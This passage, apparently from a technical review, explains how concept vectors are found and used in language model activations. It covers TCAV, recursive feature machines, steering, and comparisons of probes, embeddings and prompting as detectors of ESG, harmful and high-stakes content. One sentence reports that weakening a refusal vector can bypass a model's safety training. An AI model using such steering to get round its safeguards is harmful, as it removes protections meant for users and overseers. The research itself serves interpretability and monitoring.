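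The choice of negatives affects what the vector measures. CAVs for brown hair and black hair, each trained against random pictures, point in similar directions because both respond to hair. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues trained a relative CAV, with one concept as the positives and the other as the negatives. Projecting a picture's activations onto this vector shows which of the two concepts the picture resembles more, but not whether it contains either.

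### TCAV measures influence, not presence

Kim and colleagues built CAVs for a method called Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Write $g_k(h)$ for the network's output for class $k$, before conversion to a probability, as a function of the activation $h$ at the chosen layer. TCAV moves the activation slightly along the CAV and measures how the output changes:

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h + \epsilon v) - g_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h) \cdot v$$

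This is a directional derivative, the slope of the output in the direction $v$. The TCAV score is the share of class $k$ pictures with a positive derivative. If five zebra pictures have derivatives of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.001 and −0.1, the score for stripes is 0.8. Only the sign matters, so the picture with 0.001 contributes as much as the one with 0.4.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrained each one about 500 times with different random negative examples and kept it only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. At one layer, this test removed the CAV for dots, which had seemed important for classifying zebras.

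"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested TCAV where the right answer was known. The researchers wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image. For cucumbers, this reliance increased as the captions became less trustworthy, and the TCAV score for the image concept increased with it. Fifty people tried to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect an output. They picked the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

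TCAV thus measures a concept's influence on an output, which can differ completely from the concept's presence in the input. Suppose a network's zebra output is twice the number that encodes stripes. The derivative is then 2 for every picture, including one of a plain brown horse. If another network encodes stripes but its zebra output doesn't depend on them, the derivative is 0 even for a picture full of stripes.

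To measure presence, we need the projection instead. Kim and colleagues used a similar measure when they sorted pictures by the angle between each picture's activations and a CAV. Among pictures of stripes, the three closest to a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits and ties. A CAV captures whatever separates the examples from the negatives, which can include clothing as well as the intended concept.

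TCAV also has a problem found in linear probes, which is that the best weights for detecting a concept may not point in the direction that the concept moves the activations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, environmental content changes only $x_1$, but the best weights are (1, −0.8). Suppose an output depends only on $x_2$, the number for formal style, and increases with it. Adding environmental content wouldn't change this output. But moving along the CAV lowers $x_2$, so every derivative is negative and the TCAV score is 0, which looks like a strong negative influence. Retraining with new negatives wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each run would give the same result.

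### One round of a recursive feature machine

The linear classifier behind a CAV can miss a concept that depends nonlinearly on the activation. Recursive feature machines (RFMs) address this with a nonlinear predictor. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced RFMs, building on an observation about neural networks. Multiplying a layer's weight matrix by its own transpose shows which input directions the layer amplifies. In trained networks, this product closely resembles the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix computed from the network's gradients. Any predictor with gradients has an AGOP, so predictors other than neural networks can also use it to learn which directions matter.

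**Measure similarity.** An RFM compares the activations $x$ and $z$ of two texts with a kernel, a function that gives 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The Laplace kernel is

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-z \rVert_M}{L}\right), \qquad \lVert x-z \rVert_M = \sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}$$

The bandwidth $L$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ controls how much each difference counts toward that distance. In the first round $M$ is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. If each activation had two numbers and $M$ were $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, a difference in the first number would count twice as much as an equal difference in the second. If $M$ were $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, the second number wouldn't count.

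**Fit a predictor.** Kernel ridge regression scores a new text by a weighted sum of its similarities to the $n$ training texts:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K_M(x, x_i)$$

Let $K$ be the table of similarities between the training texts and $y$ their labels. The weights $\alpha$ minimise the squared error plus a penalty, $\lVert y - K\alpha \rVert^2 + \mu\, \alpha^\top K \alpha$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

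$$\alpha = (K + \mu I)^{-1} y$$

With 400 training texts, this is a system of 400 equations, regardless of how many numbers each activation contains. The resulting function $f$ can be nonlinear, so it can fit patterns that no weighted sum of the activation's numbers could.

**Compute its gradients.** The gradient of $f$ at a text lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. For the Laplace kernel,

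$$\nabla f(x) = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K_M(x,x_i)\, \frac{M(x-x_i)}{\lVert x-x_i \rVert_M}$$

(The kernel has a sharp peak at $x = x_i$, where the slope doesn't exist, so implementations set that term to zero.)

**Average the outer products.** Write $\gamma_i$ for the gradient of $f$ at training text $i$. The AGOP multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix, and averages over the training texts:

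$$G = \frac{\gamma_1 \gamma_1^\top + \gamma_2 \gamma_2^\top + \dots + \gamma_n \gamma_n^\top}{n}$$

To see what this matrix contains, take any direction $v$ of length 1:

$$v^\top G\, v = \frac{(v \cdot \gamma_1)^2 + (v \cdot \gamma_2)^2 + \dots + (v \cdot \gamma_n)^2}{n}$$

The right-hand side is the average squared directional derivative along $v$. The eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue maximises it, so moving along this direction changes the score more than moving along any other. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes the top eigenvectors as the input directions that most influence a predictor's output. TCAV also uses directional derivatives, but it takes them of the network's own output. An AGOP is computed from a separate predictor trained to read the concept, so it can't show whether the language model uses the concept.

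The next round sets $M = G$ and fits the predictor again with the new distances. Some versions first raise $G$ to a power, usually 1/2 (*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, 2026). After the last round, the top eigenvectors of the AGOP are the concept vectors.

Updating $M$ matters because ordinary distance is a poor measure of relevant similarity in thousands of dimensions. Suppose only one of 4,096 numbers is relevant, and two texts differ by 2 in it. If the others are independent with variance 1, they contribute about 8,190 to the squared distance. The relevant number contributes 4, or 0.05% of the total. If $M$ gives the irrelevant numbers a thousandth of the relevant number's weight, the relevant number contributes about a third of the total. The predictor then compares each text mostly with others that have a similar value for the relevant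 number.

### When the predictor is linear

For a linear predictor $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$ at every text, so

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w w^\top = w w^\top$$

Multiplying this matrix by $w$ gives $\lVert w \rVert^2 w$, and multiplying it by any vector at right angles to $w$ gives zero. The top eigenvector is therefore $w / \lVert w \rVert$, the same direction that regression found.

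More rounds don't change the direction. With $M = ww^\top$, the next fit depends on each activation only through $w \cdot x$, so its gradient points along $w$ again. For a single yes-or-no label, a linear RFM therefore offers no better direction than ridge regression. If the label depends roughly linearly on the activations, we expect a kernel RFM to find a similar direction. This is consistent with the RAPTOR experiments, where logistic regression and xRFM performed about equally well.

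### When the label is a product

Now suppose the label is $y = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. A third number, $x_3$, is irrelevant.

The Othello model has this structure. Let $x_1$ be +1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be +1 if the player about to move is black and −1 otherwise. The stone is black when both are +1 or both are −1, so the product $x_1 x_2$ gives its colour.

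No linear method can detect this label. The positive points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the negative points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The difference in means is zero, and so are the weights from ridge regression.

A predictor that has learned $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ has the gradient $(x_2, x_1, 0)$. Since $x_1^2 = x_2^2 = 1$ at every point, and $x_1 x_2$ averages to zero,

$$G = \frac{1}{4}\sum \begin{pmatrix} x_2^2 & x_1 x_2 & 0 \\ x_1 x_2 & x_1^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

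The AGOP has found the plane that matters and discarded the third number.

A real kernel predictor only gets there over several rounds. We can calculate the rounds exactly if we replace the Laplace kernel with a Gaussian one, $\exp(-\lVert x-z\rVert_M^2/4)$, let $x_3$ also be ±1, and train on all eight points without a ridge penalty. The AGOP is diagonal in every round, with these entries:

| Round | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ relative to $x_1$ |
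|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.072 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.0012 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.474 | 0.0000004 | 0.0001% |

The first fit's output still changes with $x_3$, because similarity falls with distance in every direction. It changes more with $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the second round gives $x_3$ less weight, and by the third round $x_3$ has almost no effect. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a more general result for labels that depend on the input through only a few directions. Under its assumptions, the AGOP of the first fit already identifies the space these directions span, even though that fit mostly captures the simpler part of the label. The next round then amplifies these directions.

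But a direction in the right plane can still fail to detect the concept. Projecting onto the first axis gives a score of $x_1$, which is +1 for half of the positives and half of the negatives, so its AUC is 0.5. The second axis also has an AUC of 0.5. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, software may return any other direction in the plane, such as the diagonal. Along the diagonal, the positives score 1.41 or −1.41 and the negatives score 0, so the AUC is again 0.5.

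Keeping both projections helps only if a second stage can combine them nonlinearly. A linear classifier on the two projections can classify at most three of the four points correctly. A second stage that multiplies the two projections, or a second RFM trained on them, can classify all four correctly.

Thresholding a projection can fail even when a concept depends on a single direction. For example, "strongly opinionated review" covers both very positive and very negative reviews. A kernel RFM could correctly identify the sentiment direction, but opinionated reviews lie at both ends of it and neutral ones in the middle, so no single threshold separates them.

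### From eigenvectors to a score

In February 2026, *Science* published a method by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin that applies RFMs to language model activations. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of finding a vector for "conspiracy theorist" using 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 others. The method needed fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor to find a concept and steer towards it, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

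To detect a concept in text, the method works as follows:

1. Run the labelled training texts through the frozen model and store one activation per layer for each text.
2. Train a separate RFM on each layer, for eight rounds, and keep its top eigenvectors. The team kept between one and three for yes-or-no concepts, and six for a task with six classes.
3. Project the activations of a separate set of validation texts onto these vectors. With 32 layers and two vectors per layer, each text now has 64 scores.
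4. Train a second-stage predictor to combine the scores into one. The team tried linear regression, logistic regression and another RFM.

In symbols, with $v_{\ell,k}$ for the $k$-th vector of layer $\ell$ and $g$ for the second stage,

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = g\big(v_{1,1} \cdot h^{(1)}(x),\; v_{1,2} \cdot h^{(1)}(x),\; \dots,\; v_{\ell,k} \cdot h^{(\ell)}(x),\; \dots\big)$$

The separate validation texts serve the same purpose as out-of-fold scores in stacking. Using them is simpler than nested cross-validation, but the layer predictors can't learn from the validation labels.

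The eigenvectors also need a sign. If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, and the AGOP doesn't determine which one points towards the concept, because squaring the gradients removes their sign. Reversing every label would change $f$ to $-f$ but leave $G$ the same. Beaglehole's team therefore projected the training texts onto each eigenvector and flipped the vector if the projections correlated negatively with the labels.

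A wrong sign does little harm to detection with a trained second stage, because that stage can give the score a negative weight. But it would distort a plain average across layers, and in steering it would push the model away from the concept. The rule fails in the product example because every direction in the plane has zero correlation with the label. Neither sign is correct, since moving along $x_1$ raises the label when $x_2$ is +1 and lowers it when $x_2$ is −1.

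The second stage determines how much of the RFM's nonlinearity remains in the final score. When Beaglehole's team used linear or logistic regression, they kept only one vector per layer. Before any conversion to a probability, the combined score is then a weighted sum of activations, as with stacked linear probes, and the nonlinear predictor only chooses the directions. This version can't detect a product from within one layer, but it can still succeed if the language model has computed the product itself and encodes it as a direction in another layer. An RFM as the second stage can combine scores nonlinearly, though neither kind of second stage was better on every benchmark.

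One practical advantage of fitting a regression is that the labels don't have to be yes or no. Beaglehole's team trained an RFM on product reviews with ratings from one to five stars, which methods that compare two classes can't use directly. (Ordinary ridge regression can.)

### Steering with the same vectors

Researchers also use concept vectors for steering, where they add a multiple $\alpha$ of each layer's vector to its activations:

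$$\tilde{h}^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. MIT News describes how Beaglehole's team strengthened "conspiracy theorist" in a model that also processes images, which then explained a famous Apollo 17 photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. UC San Diego reports that the team tested 512 concepts, from moods to fears, and that weakening refusal could bypass a model's safety training.

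Whether steering works depends heavily on which token's activation the vector comes from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested this in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, using Llama-3.1-8B and the same 512 concepts. Every training prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply. RFM vectors from the first of these tokens steered the model successfully towards 74.5% of fears, compared with only 9 to 12% for vectors from the other three. For moods, the first token had the lowest success rate, 72.5%, while the third had a rate of 99.0%.

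In Davarmanesh and colleagues' training data, half of the prompts began with an instruction that activates the concept, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. Their remedy was to choose, in each layer, the token with the most attention to this instruction. This raised the average steering success rate from 61.3% with the best single token to 78.2%. Linear regression, logistic regression and difference in means showed similar gains, so a poor result from any of these methods may be due to the choice of token rather than the method. These results are for steering, and the best token for detection could be different.

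A vector that steers a model well may detect the concept poorly. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared RFM vectors with directions learned by two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT. The fine-tuned directions steered the models effectively but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions. The RFM vectors did both well, probably because the RFM was trained to predict concept labels, while the fine-tuning methods were trained only to produce the desired output.

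### What theory guarantees

Linear RFMs are the best understood. When there are several labels, such as six kinds of factual error, the linear predictor is a matrix $F$ with one row of weights per label. The AGOP is then $F^\top F$, which can have several important eigenvectors.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, proved that linear RFMs include a much older algorithm, iteratively reweighted least squares. This algorithm repeats a regression, each time placing a larger penalty on directions that had little weight in the previous round, so it favours solutions that use few directions. Raising the AGOP to a higher power strengthens this preference.

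Their proof covers predictors that fit the training data perfectly. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, extended the connection to noisy labels and a ridge penalty. They also worked out what happens in each round if data are unlimited and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. The first update identifies the relevant directions exactly, and later updates only change their weights. If a direction has true strength $s$ and the current estimate is $f_t$, the next estimate is

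$$f_{t+1} = s\, \frac{\sqrt{f_t^2 + \epsilon}}{\sqrt{f_t^2 + \epsilon} + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every direction's weight above zero. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a strong and a weak direction develop very differently:

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| True strength | 2 | 0.2 |
| First fit (ordinary ridge) | 1.54 | 0.154 |
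| After one update | 1.67 | 0.068 |
| After two updates | 1.70 | 0.037 |
| Limit | 1.70 | 0.008 |

Ordinary ridge regression shrinks both estimates by 23%. The updates then restore part of the strong direction and almost erase the weak one. Suppressing weak directions is useful if they are mostly noise, but it could also remove a real aspect of a concept if that aspect has only a small effect on the labels.

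Cheng and colleagues also proved a bound on the error caused by limited data. With $n$ examples and $d$ numbers per input, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided $n$ is at least some multiple of $d$. The error doesn't build up over the rounds, even though each round uses the same examples. A typical concept vector is computed from 400 texts with 4,096 numbers per activation, which makes $\sqrt{d/n}$ 3.2, so the result doesn't guarantee a small error there.

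Real activations also violate the assumption about the inputs, because their numbers are correlated and have unequal variances. The directions may then rotate from round to round, and the exact formula no longer applies. Cheng and colleagues found the predicted fall in error on web text, where the assumptions don't hold either, but they used about a billion examples with 20,000 numbers each. They leave open whether errors stay under control in nonlinear RFMs, the kind Beaglehole's team used, when every round reuses the same data.

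## Which method detects concepts in text most accurately?

Hazenoot and colleagues compared six ways of detecting ESG content on the same labelled texts: linear probes, RFM concept vectors, the models' own answers, text embeddings, word counts and fine-tuned classifiers. The probes beat the concept vectors and the models' own answers. An embedding model did about as well as the probes, and small fine-tuned classifiers did slightly better. The probes were trained and tested on the same kind of text. When the test texts come from a different source than the training texts, asking a large model can work better than probing it.

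### How the ESG study worked

The data come from Schimanski and colleagues, who in 2024 published 2,000 expert-labelled sentences, drawn from a corpus of 13.8 million, for each of three concepts: environmental, social and governance. Each set contains 1,000 sentences shared by all three sets, 500 that match keywords for the concept, 250 from the same domain without a keyword filter, and 250 general ones. The concept is present in 33% of the environmental set, 40% of the social set and 27% of the governance set. Each concept is probably rarer in an unfiltered report, because the keyword search favours sentences about it.

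Hazenoot and colleagues used four frozen models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B (with its weights compressed to 8 bits). With three concepts, this gives twelve combinations of model and concept. They compared six kinds of method:

- The linear probe is the stacked version, which combines scores from many layers. For each combination, they used whichever pooling had the best validation accuracy.
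- For the RFM, they took the top five eigenvectors in every layer, based on the last token. A sentence's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and a concept vector, averaged over all layers. They tested the first vector alone and the average of all five.
- The own answer compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked about the sentence.
- The embedding baseline uses Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, with an instruction that describes the concept placed before each sentence, and a logistic regression on the resulting vectors.
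- The best of three word-count baselines is TF-IDF, which gives each word or two-word phrase a higher value the more often it occurs in the sentence and the rarer it is elsewhere. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each. The other two baselines use a 16-term word list and a model that sorts words into 25 topics.
- The fine-tuned classifiers are RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa, two language models from 2019 with well under a billion parameters. Their results are the ones Schimanski and colleagues published.

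For the RFM, the researchers split each set into 1,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test sentences. They scored the model's own answers on the same 500 test sentences. The probe, embedding and word-count results come from five-fold cross-validation over all 2,000 sentences, so these classifiers trained on 1,600 sentences in each fold.

### Accuracy and AUC

For methods run on all four models, the table gives the lowest and highest results. The last row gives the accuracy of a program that labels every sentence negative.

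| Method | Env. accuracy | Env. AUC | Social accuracy | Social AUC | Gov. accuracy | Gov. AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.943–0.951 | 0.982–0.985 | 0.915–0.922 | 0.972–0.976 | 0.859–0.863 | 0.909–0.913 |
| RFM, first vector | 0.892–0.936 | 0.962–0.984 | 0.818–0.868 | 0.907–0.943 | 0.770–0.846 | 0.811–0.877 |
| Own answer | 0.864–0.930 | 0.969–0.980 | 0.804–0.836 | 0.860–0.937 | 0.756–0.842 | 0.830–0.861 |
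| Embedding | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.836 | 0.918 |
| TF-IDF | 0.883 | 0.954 | 0.865 | 0.943 | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuned (better of two) | 0.957 | – | 0.934 | – | 0.897 | – |
| Always "no" | 0.671 | 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.5 |

The best probe was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the best fine-tuned classifier on environmental content, 1.2 points on social and 3.3 on governance. The governance figure uses a probe with a different pooling method, whose accuracy was 0.864. The fine-tuned classifiers' accuracy varied by about 1 point between folds, so only the governance gap is clearly larger than this variation.

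The probe's accuracy varied by less than 1 point between models, although the largest has about four times as many parameters as the smallest. A researcher who wants a probe can therefore start with an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied more for the models' own answers (3 to 9 points) and the first RFM vector (4 to 8 points).

Whether probes outperform embeddings depends on the metric. On governance, the best probe in the table was 2.7 points more accurate than the embedding baseline, but the baseline had the higher AUC (0.918 against 0.913). The baseline's AUC was also level or slightly higher on social content (0.977 against 0.976). The best probe had a higher AUC only on environmental content (0.985 against 0.981). All of these AUC differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

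The governance accuracies differ because the two classifiers strike different balances between missed sentences and false alarms. The researchers trained the embedding classifier with balanced class weights, so the rarer positives counted as much in total as the negatives. This led it to label more sentences as positive. Its precision of 0.653 and recall of 0.833 imply that it missed about 90 of the 538 governance sentences and wrongly flagged about 238 others. The probe on Qwen-3-14B missed about 167 and wrongly flagged about 108. The probe therefore made fewer errors in total, about 275 compared with 328, but the embedding classifier is preferable if missed sentences matter more than false alarms. The embedding classifier's F1 of 0.731 is almost the same as the best probe's 0.733.

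TF-IDF did surprisingly well. On governance, it was within a point of the best probe and more accurate than every RFM version. It also had a higher AUC on social and governance content than any of the four models' own answers. TF-IDF relies only on which words and phrases occur, but it was trained on 1,600 labelled sentences, while the models answered without any. Much of the probe's lead over the models' own answers could therefore come from the labels rather than from anything special about activations.

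### Paired tests on the same sentences

The probe and RFM results in the table come from different test procedures, which could explain the difference in their scores. To rule this out, Hazenoot and colleagues retrained the probe on the RFM's 1,000 training sentences and scored it on the same 500 test sentences. They then used a paired bootstrap, which draws 500 test sentences at random with replacement, scores both methods on them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the differences shows how much of a method's lead could be due to the choice of test sentences. They also corrected for making twelve comparisons, since the chance that at least one looks significant by luck grows with the number of comparisons.

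The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in all twelve combinations, by 6.1 percentage points on average, and the lead was significant in nine. It was also more accurate than the first RFM vector in all twelve, by 4.3 points on average, but that lead was significant in only five. With 500 test sentences, one percentage point is five sentences. On environmental content with Gemma-4-31B, for example, the probe classified only three more sentences correctly than the RFM vector did.

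The probe had a significantly higher AUC than the model's own answer in eight combinations, and a significantly higher AUC than the first RFM vector in eight. These weren't always the combinations where its accuracy lead was significant. With Llama-3.1-8B on environmental content, the probe was 7.4 points more accurate than the model's own answer, but its AUC was only 0.014 higher, which wasn't significant. Most of that accuracy gap must therefore come from the threshold used for the model's own answer. With Qwen-3-8B on governance, the probe's accuracy lead of 2.4 points wasn't significant, but its AUC lead of 0.072 was.

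The model's own answer was also at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the probe's wrapper based on the probe's accuracy, but they took the question for the model's own answer from the run that worked best for the RFM. The model's answers might have been more accurate if the question had been chosen for them.

### How many labels and how much computing time?

Hazenoot and colleagues also trained the probe on smaller samples of the 1,000 training sentences. Averaged over the four models, its test accuracy was:

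| Training labels | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.865 | 0.813 |
| 250 | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.853 |
| 1,000 | 0.944 | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| Own answer (no labels) | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.805 |
| RFM, first vector (1,000 labels) | 0.915 | 0.848 | 0.821 |

With 100 labels, the probe matched or beat the model's own answer in eight of the twelve combinations, and with 250 labels it did so in eleven. It matched the first RFM vector, which used all 1,000 labels, in seven combinations with 100 labels and in nine with 250.

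A probe trained on 100 labels detected social content much better than asking the model did, but it was barely better for environmental content. For governance content, it did worse than the model's own answer in two of the four models. These curves are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used 500 more labelled sentences to choose the pooling, which someone with only 100 labels couldn't do.

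Computing time is unlikely to affect the choice between the activation-based methods. On three to five consumer graphics cards, the RFM took a median of 12.0 minutes per model and concept, and the probe took 43.4 minutes. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100, a data-centre processor, the RFM took less than four minutes and the probe about five, including the nested cross-validation.

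Hazenoot and colleagues call the probe a cost-effective alternative to fine-tuning, which is true of training because nobody has to adapt a model to financial text first. But scoring each sentence with the probe requires running a model with at least 8 billion parameters, whereas the more accurate RoBERTa classifiers are far smaller. For an archive of millions of sentences, scoring soon costs more than training, so fine-tuning a small model is cheaper as well as more accurate.

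### Why the RFM comparison is uneven

The result surprised Hazenoot (2026). In an earlier version of the project reported in *Measuring ESG Content in Financial Text with Frozen LLM Activations*, Hazenoot had expected the RFM to be the strongest activation-based method.

But the two methods differed in how they combined layers as well as in how they found their directions. The probe's second stage used labels to learn how much weight to give each layer, while the RFM score was an unweighted average of cosine similarities over layers. This average includes layers that carry no information about the concept, and layers whose similarities vary widely affect it more than layers whose similarities vary little, even when they are less accurate.

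A plain average over all layers can be much less accurate than an average over only the informative ones. Suppose 10 of 31 layers each separate the two classes by one standard deviation, the other 21 don't separate them at all, and the noise in each layer is independent with the same variance. An equal average of all 31 separates the classes by $10/\sqrt{31} = 1.8$ standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.90. Averaging only the ten informative layers gives $10/\sqrt{10} = 3.2$ and an AUC of 0.99. Scores from neighbouring layers are strongly correlated in practice, so the real gain from dropping the uninformative layers would be smaller.

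Averaging several vectors has the same weakness. The first RFM vector alone was more accurate than the mean of all five in nine of the twelve combinations, perhaps because the later vectors respond to features incidental to the concept. A trained second stage could have given those later vectors less weight.

Differences in pooling and wrappers can't explain the whole gap. The RFM always used the last token, and in ten combinations it had a different wrapper from the probe. But when both methods used the last token and the same wrapper on governance, the probe still beat the RFM's first vector in 20 of 21 tests.

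The RFM results also changed a lot between the two versions of the study, so a single RFM accuracy is weak evidence about the method. In Hazenoot's thesis, the first vector from Gemma-4-31B was 86.6% accurate on governance. In the later paper it was 77.0% accurate, and even the best threshold for the test sentences would have raised this only to 80.8%. The wrapper is a likely cause, since the same model reached 85.6% with a different one.

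### RFM with a trained second stage

Beaglehole's team gave both methods a trained second stage when they tested the RFM on harmful, toxic and untruthful text. In the cleanest comparison, the directions came either from an RFM or from linear regression, and a second linear regression combined the layers. The table shows F1 for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order:

| Benchmark | RFM directions | Linear regression directions | Model asked directly |
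|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.815, 0.847, 0.788 | 0.798, 0.825, 0.725 | 0.575, 0.426, 0.023 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 0.645, 0.733, 0.705 | 0.687, 0.754, 0.710 | 0.426, 0.588, 0.588 |
| TruthGen (untruthful replies) | 0.890, 0.905, 0.888 | 0.884, 0.906, 0.885 | 0.845, 0.892, 0.887 |

RFM directions did better on AgentHarm with all three models, worse on ToxicChat with all three, and about equally well on TruthGen. On average they led by half a point. The best detector on HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers, included an RFM but beat stacked linear probes by about a point or less. xRFM and logistic regression also nearly tied in the RAPTOR experiments. So the 4.3-point gap in the ESG study probably comes more from how the layer scores were combined than from the quality of RFM directions.

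Both kinds of detector usually beat the model's direct answer by a wide margin, but part of the gap may come from badly placed thresholds. For example, Gemma-2-9B's F1 of 0.023 on AgentHarm could result from answering "no" almost every time. On TruthGen, its answers were as good as either detector's.

Beaglehole's team also prompted GPT-4o as a judge, and its F1 was only 0.127 on AgentHarm and 0.544 on ToxicChat. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result doesn't show whether a detector built on an 8-billion-parameter model would beat a current model used as a judge. On ToxicChat, a small classifier fine-tuned for that dataset had an F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.754 for the best activation-based detector.

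### Five hundred concepts instead of three

Three financial concepts are a narrow basis for general advice. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by working the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The test set also contained hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

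One of the methods was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. A language model then describes what each direction seems to respond to, so that a user can look up a concept by its description. The average AUCs were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
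| Prompting a separate language model | 0.929 |
| SAE direction chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE direction chosen by description | 0.695 |

The difference in means and the linear probe were statistically tied, whereas in Sadeghi and Becker's tests the difference in means was far behind the best probe. The tie may be because the covariance that a probe uses is hard to estimate from only 144 examples. The concepts may also be easier. Wu and colleagues took them from descriptions of SAE directions, which they note tend to be about single words rather than abstract ideas.

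The SAE scored low mostly because its direction was chosen by description. The dictionary usually contained a more useful direction, and when Wu and colleagues used the training labels to pick the one with the highest AUC, the average rose from 0.695 to 0.917. When labels are available, though, a difference in means is simpler and more accurate.

Simple word counts were less than 0.03 behind the best method. In this test, GPT-4o mini generated the positives and Gemma generated most of the negatives, so a classifier can score well by picking up differences in style. Word counts fell much further behind when concepts were rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of examples were positive, and chose the threshold that maximised F1. The F1 of word counts fell from about 0.89 to 0.53, that of the difference in means from about 0.92 to 0.75, and that of prompting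 to about 0.48.

F1 falls this much because, when negatives far outnumber positives, even a low false-positive rate produces many false detections. Suppose a detector finds 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. Among 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it makes 900 correct detections and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.94. Among 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, it makes 90 correct detections and 99 false ones, and F1 falls to 0.62. The AUC is the same in both cases. For rare concepts, F1 depends mostly on how many negatives score as high as the positives, and detectors with slightly different AUCs can differ greatly in that number.

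### When the test texts differ from the training texts

In the ESG study, the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of sentence. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried the harder task of recognising conversations in which a model's reply could do significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, but the test texts came from six other datasets, including medical records, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which makes the task easier than real monitoring.

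The researchers trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and compared them with prompted and fine-tuned models from the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. They gave each prompted model two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them instead of having it write an answer.

The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. They outperformed models with 1 billion parameters and prompted versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the larger prompted models did better than the probes. Those larger models included Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probes read. Asking the model therefore worked better than probing it, the reverse of the ESG result.

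The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used on its own where false alarms directly affect users.

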